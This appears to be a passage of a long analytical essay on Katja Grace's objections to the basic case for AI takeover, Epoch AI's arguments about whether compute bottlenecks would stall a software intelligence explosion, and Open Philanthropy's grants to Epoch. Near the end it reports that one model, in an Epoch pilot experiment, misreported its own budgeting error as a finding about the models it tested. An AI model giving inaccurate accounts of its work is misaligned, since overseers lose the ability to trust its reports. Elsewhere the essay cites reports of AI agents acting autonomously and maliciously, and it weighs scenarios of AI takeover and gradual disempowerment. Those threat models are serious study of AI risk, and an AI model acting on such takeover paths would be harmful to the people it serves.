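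One AI that is somewhat smarter than a person therefore shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace estimates that expecting a slightly superhuman machine to invent far better weapons on its own is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Grace also thinks such a machine would probably sell its work, as people do, because joining the economy pays better than building a private stock of technology. But if people own the AI, they get the money. The AI may also have no property, vote or legal standing, and people may distrust it. Greater intelligence doesn't reliably overcome such disadvantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and she cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

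Grace weakened this objection herself. She guessed that AI would easily beat humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, the two skills she thinks made humans powerful. If so, her account of human success may imply better prospects for AI. The objection still gives a reason to expect that AI with roughly human abilities would not destroy the world immediately, and would gain power more slowly than people imagine.

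Several smaller objections support the same conclusion. A person with good AI tools may be nearly as capable as an independent AI. An employer who can't tell what an AI wants has a reason to hire someone else. Taking over the universe would take so much effort and so many resources that it would be a silly way to pursue most goals, including Grace's own wish for "some good romance". The risk also depends on how much thinking AI does in total. If all of it together were slightly more capable than von Neumann, it probably couldn't take over the world, but a million civilizations' worth probably could.

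Jenner and Treutlein mostly set this group of counterarguments aside because, if developers keep making AI more capable, the limits of the first slightly superhuman system matter little. Their argument also doesn't require AI to have much room for improvement at every task, as long as it has plenty at taking over. This counts against the claim that humanity will be safe indefinitely, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden takeover. It also leaves open whether AI systems would rather earn their living inside human institutions than try to seize power. The power a takeover requires isn't fixed, because people will get better at controlling AI and may use some systems to watch others.

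In the discussion under the reply, one of its two authors agreed that they had not dealt with this well. The author suspected that things could still go badly without a revolt, because people might own the whole economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want. Grace's outline of the basic case already includes this possibility.

### The same argument about corporations

For the last objection, Grace rewrote the basic case with corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would choose, and a company that maximizes revenue may be useful for a while and then do serious harm. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. The three steps then imply that corporations will take control of the future from humans and leave it about as bad as an empty universe. Corporations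 do cause problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity, so the argument seems to prove too much.

Grace anticipated the objection that corporations differ from AI because they consist of humans, who can restrain them, and because they may not be smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answered that anyone who relies on these differences must write them into the original argument, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations.

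Jenner and Treutlein then described differences between corporations and AI. They argued that a corporation can't grow more powerful than everyone else combined, because it employs a small part of humanity and its staff have their own goals and spend much of their effort coordinating. They saw no such limit on AI. This is a good answer, and it gives Grace what she asked for. Her objection works against the basic case as she wrote it, but not against a version that adds the premise that AI can grow far beyond the combined abilities of humans. People who make that argument then need evidence for the premise.

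### What AI agents have done to the objections

Grace's post is dated three months before ChatGPT appeared, and the development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, has since tested some of her scenarios. One that has aged badly accompanied her second objection to goal-directedness, that nobody knew how strong the pressures toward agency were or how much agency a disaster would require. If this gap in the argument mattered, she expected people to want mostly systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything.

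AI companies build agents on purpose. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest tasks that AI completed with 80% success in April 2026 would have taken an expert an hour and a half. The typical forecaster expected that to rise to three to four hours by the end of the year. METR added a newer Anthropic model in May. In *AI Probability Trees*, an interview recorded after her 2023 talk, Grace said that people "are already trying to make things like agents".

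Her idea of the weak pseudo-agent has held up better. An agent can spend hours on a program and still have no goals beyond it. METR's figure measures the difficulty of the work, not how far into the future a system's goals extend, so it also does little to weaken her point that AI with only short-term goals would have no reason to take over. The figure does weaken her comparison between agents and people with tools, since the person has less to add when an agent can do more of the job alone.

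In Grace's sketch of a world of pseudo-agents, they also "rarely do anything shocking". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously in ways people did not understand. These cases count against her sketch and her guess that training would produce roughly the goals it aimed for. They support her other argument, that employers have reason to distrust AI, though companies use agents anyway.

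Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown, among other things. Nobody has yet tested Grace's objections about power against a system with those abilities.

### AI Impacts' surveys and its later list

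Since 2016, when 352 people took part, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the typical researcher's probability that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5%, the same as in 2016. A different survey had found 2% on a similar question.

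The 2023 survey asked four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. On one question, 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

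The answers depend a great deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event at which the organizers asked the audience a similar question before it began. The average answer was 50.5%, but the audience had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, and the wording differed a little.

AI Impacts' surveys are weak evidence of whether a funder would tolerate unwelcome results, because safety donors had little reason to object to these. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, which means that most AI researchers expect humanity to survive. But 5% is a very high chance of extinction, and donors can cite it as proof that the worry isn't confined to a small movement.

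In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), a podcast interview, Grace explained that questions such as whether there will be an intelligence explosion are hard to answer directly, so AI Impacts splits them into smaller questions until it reaches some it can answer. One of these, which led to its study of sudden technological jumps, is how often earlier technologies leapt ahead of their past rate of progress, since frequent leaps would make a leap in AI less surprising.

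In her 2022 post, Grace also questions two common arguments for a very fast takeoff. The first is that AI will improve AI in a feedback loop. Grace replies that technology already helps people improve technology and that feedback loops can run at any speed, so someone who expects an explosion must show that this one is fast. The second is that a small difference between human and chimpanzee brains led to an enormous difference in ability. Grace suggests that the main change may have been the ability to communicate, which would not give AI the same boost. She had collected many other arguments for a jump near human level and found none very compelling.

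The 2022 post was meant as preparation for pages that appeared two years later. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) put the basic case first and kept several of her objections to it, including the one about corporations. Most of the other arguments could hold even if the basic case fails. One is that AI will speed up the invention of other deadly technologies and put them in more hands. Another is that people who get along today might, with vastly more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic, and the list includes Grace among those who have discussed this argument favorably. Grace and Young warn that the ten arguments don't all rest on independent evidence, so readers can't simply add them up.

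### What Grace herself believes

Grace concluded in her 2022 post that the risk is "a reasonable concern" but hard to see as "overwhelmingly likely". She called this her current guess, since she had yet to review other people's arguments.

A few months later, in the 2023 talk, she treated thinking as a resource, like gasoline, and estimated how much of the thinking done by AI would go toward bad futures. She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents and that they would spend half their thinking on their own goals, or 14% of all AI thinking. The agents would also control a fifth of the thinking done by the other 72%, adding about 14% more. If half of the agents had bad goals, about 14% of all AI thinking would serve bad ends.

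That is an average, and the danger lies in worlds where bad goals get more thinking than good ones. In a fuller version of the model, those worlds had a 27% probability. Grace lowered this to 18%, partly because agents with different bad goals would get in one another's way and partly because AI might not be able to own anything. Her overall probability of doom that morning was 19%, though she said she might change it the next day.

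She used different steps in the interview for *AI Probability Trees*, which looked only as far as 2040. She gave a 50% chance that AI tools could by then run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. If so, she gave a 70% chance that agents would control most resources, a 90% chance that they would achieve their goals, and a 50% chance that those goals would be bad. These multiply to about 16%, or about 15% after accounting for the chance that policy would slow AI down.

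She first put the chance of bad goals at 25% but raised it because the results seemed too low, which roughly doubled the final figure. Her numbers therefore reflect how worried she already was at least as much as they measure the danger. Still, her 19% is almost four times the median researcher's estimate in AI Impacts' own surveys.

Among the five meanings of "skeptical", the post best fits the view that an argument for catastrophe has gaps. In the 2023 talk she said that an AI catastrophe, if it came, would be "the worst thing that's ever happened". A donor who feared AI could read the list and find no reason to stop giving. This makes AI Impacts a weaker example of tolerated dissent than the post's title suggests.

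Grace doesn't think the benefits justify hurrying either. On 22 December 2022, ten weeks after her counterarguments came out, the AI Impacts blog published her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". In the interview, she said that societies have slowed down valuable technologies many times, though people often assume this is impossible. Her examples were human cloning and genetic engineering, which have moved slowly given how much money people could make from them. She added that this is true worldwide and that China isn't racing ahead of America in these fields. She gave policy a 25% chance of delaying human-level AI by ten years, and thought that such a delay would remove 30% of the danger.

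In the 2023 talk, Grace said the usual arguments for AI risk had probably been collected by people who were keener to explain why AI is dangerous than to check whether it is. Grace, whose work safety donors fund, was describing the same selection effect as Thorstad. She thought she was biased the other way, because she would rather find out that everything is fine. On her first day in America, in 2008, a stranger hosting her had urged her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. She wasn't convinced then, and said she would think about it.

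Her recent writing sounds more worried. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that AI which does everything better than humans would also beat them at earning, investing, persuading and politics. Although she doubted in 2022 that intelligence would win out over money, allies and legal rights, she now writes that if powerful AI agents have their own agendas, "those agendas will win out", perhaps in "a trillion small familiar ways". She may not have changed her mind entirely, since the 2022 post was mostly about slightly superhuman AI and allowed that stronger systems might take power in the long run. Five days after the essay, Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, recommended a podcast by Ben Bradford, a journalist at the American public radio network NPR, which she described as a version of "my case for AI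 x-risk".

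## What Epoch AI's researchers argued about the speed of takeoff

Grace pointed out in 2022 that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could run at any speed. At Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett tried to estimate its speed. They concluded that a software-only loop would probably stall, because AI research needs computers to run experiments as well as someone to do the thinking. They expected AI to change the world mainly by spreading through the economy, a slower process that everyone would notice.

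Erdil and Barnett made this case most fully in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). In the discussion under the post, one of them still wrote that AI would in the long run reach or exceed human performance "across virtually all domains of ability". The two disagreed about dates. In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less everything people can), they said Erdil's forecast timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's. Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was then 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

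Erdil published his forecasts in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts Epoch as a whole doesn't necessarily endorse. He wrote that many of his colleagues expected faster progress than he did.

### Growth from ordinary work

The heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, tend to stress cures for diseases and faster scientific discovery when they talk about the future of AI. Erdil and Barnett thought research mattered less than this emphasis suggests. According to US government statistics, private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 1988 to 2022, and Erdil and Barnett estimated that public R&D added about as much. Labor productivity grew 1.9% a year over the same period, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines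 and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the rest.

They inferred that the owners of capable AI would use it mostly to replace ordinary labor, on which the US spends about twenty times as much as on R&D labor. The larger economy could then reinvest its output in chips, factories and power plants, and might eventually grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. World output now grows about 3% a year, so at ten times that rate it would double in less than three years. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the most disruptive economic event in history.

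The historical figures are weaker evidence than they look because they measure what research contributed when only humans could do it, not what a thousand times as much research would contribute. Erdil and Barnett did consider the objection that the statistics undercount research. They calculated that even if R&D caused all the growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, a given percentage increase in R&D spending would raise output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labor.

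They also argued that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They went through fourteen tasks that make up the work of a medical scientist and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others called for things like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies.

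Medical scientists are a poor model for AI researchers, though, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that the work is still messier than writing code and thinking about results, so automating it should be about as hard as automating remote work in general. If he is wrong, AI could automate its own research before it automates most office jobs.

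The order of automation affects how much warning people would get before a catastrophe. In Erdil and Barnett's scenario, several waves of job losses would transform public opinion before AI could do anything more drastic, so governments would have years of warning. If AI research is automated first, the most important changes could happen inside a few data centers, where outsiders would see little of them.

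### Why experiments could hold everything up

The argument for a software-only explosion assumes that AI can do AI research as well as people can. A company could then run many copies on the chips it already owns, and the copies would find ways to make AI run on less computation. The same chips could run more copies, which would find further savings. Because this loop requires no new chips, it could go as fast as the copies can think.

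The copies supply only the thinking, however. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, and that takes chips. If the number of chips stays the same, a thousand times as many researchers have to share them.

Economists describe situations like this with a production function that has "constant elasticity of substitution". Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research and K the computing power available for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. If the two count equally, the pace of software progress, Y, is

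Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well one input can stand in for the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the other. When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If compute stays at 1 and AI supplies a thousand times as much thinking as today, the sum in the brackets is about 0.53, since 1,000 to the power −0.4 is about 0.06. Raising 0.53 to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, shows that progress would be about 4.9 times as fast.

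| Thinking, relative to today | Poor substitutes (ρ = −0.4) | Middle case (ρ = 0) | Good substitutes (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times as fast | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 times | 1,000 times | about 250,000 times |
| Unlimited | 5.7 times | no cap | no cap |

If extra researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, even an infinite number of them would make software improve less than six times as fast as now. The pace would then fall, because good ideas get harder to find and each takes more experiments than the last. Erdil and Barnett thought this software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. To continue, the AI would need more chips, and so mines, factories and power stations, which would involve a large part of the economy.

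Their evidence that AI research works like this was indirect. In April 2025, Besiroglu and Erdil gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in their new startup. Besiroglu noted that traditional software had improved by about 30% a year, close to the rate for hardware. In AI, both computing power and software began to improve much faster after the rise of deep learning. He also said that the important inventions tend to come from labs with a lot of chips, and that many of them are about using chips better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example, because it let developers make more use of parallel computing.

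Patel didn't think this showed that compute had caused the progress. He said OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less of it. Erdil replied that compute and culture are complements, so a lab with plenty of chips and a bad culture will also do poorly. He compared research to an army, which needs good leadership but won't get far with a hundred soldiers, however good its general is. His reply explains OpenAI's success, but it also makes the theory hard to test by comparing labs, because either compute or culture can explain why a given lab wins.

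### Returns to research effort

Even with enough compute, the loop might slow down because ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the number of researchers doubles.

If r is 1.4, doubling the number of researchers eventually produces 1.4 doublings of software efficiency. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the next round starts with more than double the staff and takes less time, causing an explosion in progress. If r is 0.7, each round adds less than the last and progress slows. At the dividing line, where r is 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate.

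Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced work by Besiroglu, Erdil and their Epoch colleagues that estimated r for several kinds of software, including programs that play games, recognize images or solve logic problems. The results were mixed. The best data, on the training of image-recognition models, gave a value of about 1.4. Erdil and Barnett, the two best-known skeptics of a software explosion, summed up the findings by saying that an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. Nearly all their doubt therefore rests on the need for experiments.

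In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale worked out how the two questions fit together. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where F is research effort, a mixture of thinking and compute. The exponent φ shows whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. If thinking were all that mattered, F would grow in step with A, and the growth rate of A would keep rising whenever φ + λ is greater than 1, or equivalently, whenever r = λ/(1 − φ) is greater than 1.

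The need for compute changes the condition:

- If thinking can easily replace compute (σ above 1), an explosion still needs r above 1.
- In the middle case (σ equal to 1), the bar is higher. If compute and thinking count equally, r has to be above 2.
- If the two are complements (σ below 1), an explosion needs φ above 1. Ideas would then be getting easier to find so quickly that a fixed staff of humans could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

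Epoch's figure of 1.4 is enough for an explosion if thinking can replace compute, but falls short in the middle case if the two count equally. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached a similar result from rough data on AI labs. It estimated that compute makes about two-thirds of the contribution to research, which cut the effective returns about threefold, to well below 1. The data are poor, and the post mainly proposed that labs run experiments, such as giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets, so that the debate need not rely on averages.

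### Forethought's reply

The most thorough answer to Erdil and Barnett was Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI. Davidson called the shortage of compute the best objection to such an explosion, but argued that estimates borrowed from economics overstated it.

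Davidson's best point is that the cap itself seems too low. If ρ is −0.4, then trillions of superintelligent researchers, working today on existing chips, could make software improve only about six times as fast. Davidson had asked AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop hopeless ones early and tune every part of the system. He thought a cap below ten was implausible and one below thirty doubtful. A washing-machine factory, where estimates like Erdil and Barnett's come from, offers far fewer chances of that kind. Both his argument and the choice of a factory as the model rest on intuition.

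Davidson also noted that economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter ones. In an informal survey, eight AI researchers guessed that if everyone in a lab were as good as its best employee, progress would be about six times as fast as with a staff of median employees. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the figure Epoch borrowed leaves this effect out entirely.

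Better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a model takes half the computation to train, the same chips can test twice as many ideas. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson replied that the world could run fewer and fewer of those over the past decade, because the largest models grew faster than the total stock of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow down. That is good but not decisive evidence, because labs also hired many researchers over the same decade, which may have hidden the effect of the shortage.

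Other parts of the reply are more speculative. Over the long run, economies seem to find ways around bottlenecks, which is why economists often put ρ close to 0 when they model long-run growth. Davidson suggested fast-thinking AI could reorganize its research in days or weeks, while human industries take decades to reorganize. He also thought AI could improve by several routes, and that only one of them had to use little compute.

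Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the cap is 32 times today's pace, and he argued that this cap would make little difference early in an explosion. But by the formula above, a thousandfold increase in thinking speeds up progress about 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 32 times if it is 0, so the difference already matters by then. Overall, he estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective computing power at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Erdil gave about a 10% chance over a decade to a somewhat different event, a tenfold acceleration lasting at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. Davidson said it was hard to know whether he really disagreed with Epoch about the conclusion.

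The two sides also used the same numbers. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* drew heavily on the returns that Besiroglu and his colleagues had measured, as did an earlier Forethought paper arguing that an explosion was plausible. The forecasts in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* also draw on Epoch's work.

### Trying to measure the bottleneck

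Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed manufacturing figure with one from AI labs. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if labs can easily swap one for the other, they should have bought far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

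The straightforward calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, well into the range where an intelligence explosion is possible. When the researchers accounted for the growing size of the largest models, assuming that useful experiments must grow with them, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments. So the same data support both sides, depending on whether research needs raw compute or experiments close to the size of the largest models.

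The second result is less reliable because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for labs' research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. That comes close to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They said this could make the estimate badly wrong. The first result avoids the worst of this problem, but it relies on the same assumption to measure research compute.

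Patel also said in the interview that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. They had answered about a third as much as usual. The formula gives almost exactly that figure for good substitutes and about a tenth for poor ones.

Erdil replied that one researcher who loses compute still benefits from discoveries that others make with theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has thirty times less compute. Besiroglu said that some labs give teams different amounts of compute and staff, and that he would love to see the results, but the labs haven't published them. He warned that even those results might not settle the question, because no lab would choose a mix as lopsided as an intelligence explosion would create.

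### Twenty years to automate remote work

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil gave a median of about twenty years until AI could do everything that people can do remotely, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. How fast AI would improve after that is a separate question, but he linked the two because he thought most forecasts that AI would reach that point within a few years relied on a software explosion.

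Erdil began by estimating that jobs people can do remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter, about $20 billion, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between. He cited internet companies as a precedent. Their combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash.

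He also estimated that if a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, then in twenty years $10 trillion a year could buy roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. He doubted that early AI workers would need much less computation than people. He wrote that computers may be billions of times faster than humans at arithmetic, but they are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps.

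Besiroglu told Patel that AI had gained a major new ability about once every three years, as the compute for the largest models grew roughly a thousandfold each time. He thought AI still lacked several abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects, and that the world could afford only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in compute before AI took up a large share of world output. He and Erdil expected full automation of remote work around 2045, though Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier than Erdil's.

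Erdil said that his arguments against a software explosion were "not very strong", and that if they failed, an explosion was about as likely as not. Besiroglu made a more important concession when Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027. He answered, "Quite high." An arrival that early would leave little time to build chips, so better software would have to account for most of the progress. The case for a slow takeoff therefore depends on AGI not arriving soon, and it weakens with every year in which AI improves faster than Epoch's skeptics expected.

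### Speed and takeover

A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one in some ways. People have time to see small failures before large ones, and no lab is likely to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. But humans can also lose control slowly, so the researchers' views on takeover need to be considered separately.

All three researchers who left for Mechanize doubted the usual case for catastrophe. Patel introduced his April 2025 interview by saying that Erdil and Besiroglu thought the whole "alignment" framing was wrong. In their podcast for Epoch, Erdil and Barnett questioned the habit of treating AI's future as a choice between utopia and extinction. Barnett had gone furthest in public, arguing for years against slowing AI down. One admirer who listened to several Epoch podcasts was very confident that the founders didn't believe the classic arguments for AI risk at all. One of their investors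 defended them, saying that Barnett in particular, and Besiroglu and Erdil to a lesser extent, had engaged with those arguments much more than most people.

Erdil still rejects the prediction that AI will soon kill everyone. In November 2026 he discussed it with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the two disagreed about how well very powerful AI systems would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo objected to part of Patel's introduction, saying he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years. He thinks humans will probably have lost control to misaligned AI by then unless the companies slow down a great deal.

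Jaime Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch as director, wrote in April 2025 that he was "not very concerned about violent AI takeover" but was concerned about concentration of power and "gradual disempowerment". In gradual disempowerment, no AI rebels, but people steadily lose influence because companies and governments no longer need them. A slow, broad automation of the economy would bring this danger, which resembles what Grace described in 2026 when she wrote that AI unemployment and AI extinction were often the same.

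One critic of Mechanize argued that others usually profit more from trading with people than from seizing what they own, partly because people's work is worth something. If AI does all the work, people still have land and capital worth taking but nothing to offer in exchange. On this view, anyone who expects the whole economy to run on AI has to solve alignment, whether the transition takes two years or thirty. If Erdil and Barnett are right about broad automation, this problem is more pressing, though a sudden takeover is less likely.

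A donor who feared catastrophe would therefore have reacted differently to different people at Epoch. Few such donors would welcome Sevilla's wish for faster development, but they might well fund research on the danger he worried about. Barnett's opposition to slowing AI down conflicts with what many of them want much more directly than his forecast of where growth will come from does. The forecast of a slow takeoff, taken alone, gives donors a reason to fund different projects over a longer period, with more attention to jobs and political power.

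### The argument in late 2026

Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his views have moved somewhat closer to those of the people he used to argue with. In Patel's summary of the November discussion, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's own estimate was a little lower, "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on a lot. Both thought either probability was high enough for the world to need a serious plan, although Erdil considered it too early to pause AI development.

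In April 2025, Erdil put the chance of a tenfold software acceleration within the following decade at about 10%. He now thinks an explosion within three years is at least that likely. The two events aren't identical, but the change is large. His median date for full automation moved much less, from about 2045 to 2040. He seems to expect much the same future as before but to think it more likely that he is wrong.

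In 2025 Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil what would change their minds. Besiroglu said he would be impressed by an AI that could download an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam and play it to the end. Erdil had just said that AI seemed very far from doing so. In November 2026 Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam by the next year. He also expected robots to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. If he is right about Steam, AI will have passed Besiroglu's test roughly two years after he proposed it. Besiroglu's other test was OpenAI's revenue. He said $100 billion wouldn't surprise him much, but $500 billion would.

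Others expect an explosion much sooner than Erdil does. Paul Christiano, who started AI Impacts with Grace, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, after spending much of the previous year and a half arguing that poor learning abilities limited what AI could do.

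Epoch's own measurements partly support each side. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index of general capabilities, above the previous record of 169 and above what the recent trend predicted. They mentioned the growing discussion of AI's contributions to AI research and cautioned that the score was one data point. The computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Compute is therefore still growing quickly, whereas the software-only explosion scenario assumes a fixed supply, and its growth has not slowed sharply enough to make a shortage easy to see.

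Epoch's attempt to automate its own jobs is better evidence for Erdil's view that research is messy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that the staff do regularly and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a human who handed in such work would have had to redo it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

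In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. An AI that makes such mistakes can do a large share of a lab's work and still need a person to interpret the results. But the staff had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. As recently as that February, an Epoch researcher had found that AI failed every task he gave it from his own job.

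AI's growing share of the labs' research doesn't yet show which side is right about the bottleneck. If AI gave a lab ten times as much thinking with no more compute, the formula predicts progress 2.4 times as fast if thinking and compute are poor substitutes and 4.3 times as fast if they are good ones. Either speedup could be mistaken for an unusually productive year. The predictions separate widely only after a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in thinking, by which time progress would be dozens or hundreds of times as fast as today if the two are good substitutes. This gives Erdil a reason to keep his doubts and Kokotajlo a reason to want the plan before the evidence comes in.

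## Grants before and after the dissent

Open Philanthropy could easily have punished Epoch AI for its researchers' doubts, because Epoch depends heavily on that one donor. Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. These are the grants it lists from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving:

| Date given by Epoch | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
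| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

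The grants up to April 2025, when the three researchers announced Mechanize, total about $21.8 million. The later grants total about $26.1 million, over roughly half as much time.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which doesn't appear among Epoch's earlier donors, gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October. The fund planned to announce its main round that autumn and often gives applicants an advance, so the May grant was probably one and the two figures may overlap. Tallinn had given Epoch $600,000 directly in January 2025.

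### What the funder knew at the time

Epoch and its funder seem to disagree about the date of the $4.1 million grant. Epoch gives April 2024, and an earlier version of its funding page gave the same date, so it isn't a recent slip. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, which reproduces the funder's description, dates the two-year grant to February 2025. One date may refer to the decision and the other to the contract or the payment.

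The date doesn't change the totals, but it affects what Open Philanthropy could have known. Sevilla publicly opposed slowing AI down in January 2025. Over the next three months, Open Philanthropy gave his organization $12.7 million if the February 2025 date is right, or about $8.6 million if Epoch's date is right.

The April 2025 grant is hard to use as evidence about Mechanize. Funders usually need time to investigate a grant of $8.5 million, so Open Philanthropy may have approved it before knowing that anyone was leaving. In 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so it would have needed a renewal around then anyway. Excluding this grant, the funder gave about $13.3 million before the departures and $26.1 million after. Epoch still lists the April 2025 grant in full, and there is no sign that it acted on the calls to refund its donors.

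Coefficient Giving's next grant came eleven months after the announcement and paid for one project, the data center tracker. The one after that paid for computing. The October 2026 grant was for general support, which can pay for anything Epoch does, including newsletters in which its staff argue with people who fear AI. That makes it much less plausible that the funder still wanted Epoch's data but no longer trusted it with unrestricted money, as a suspicious observer could have concluded from the two earlier grants.

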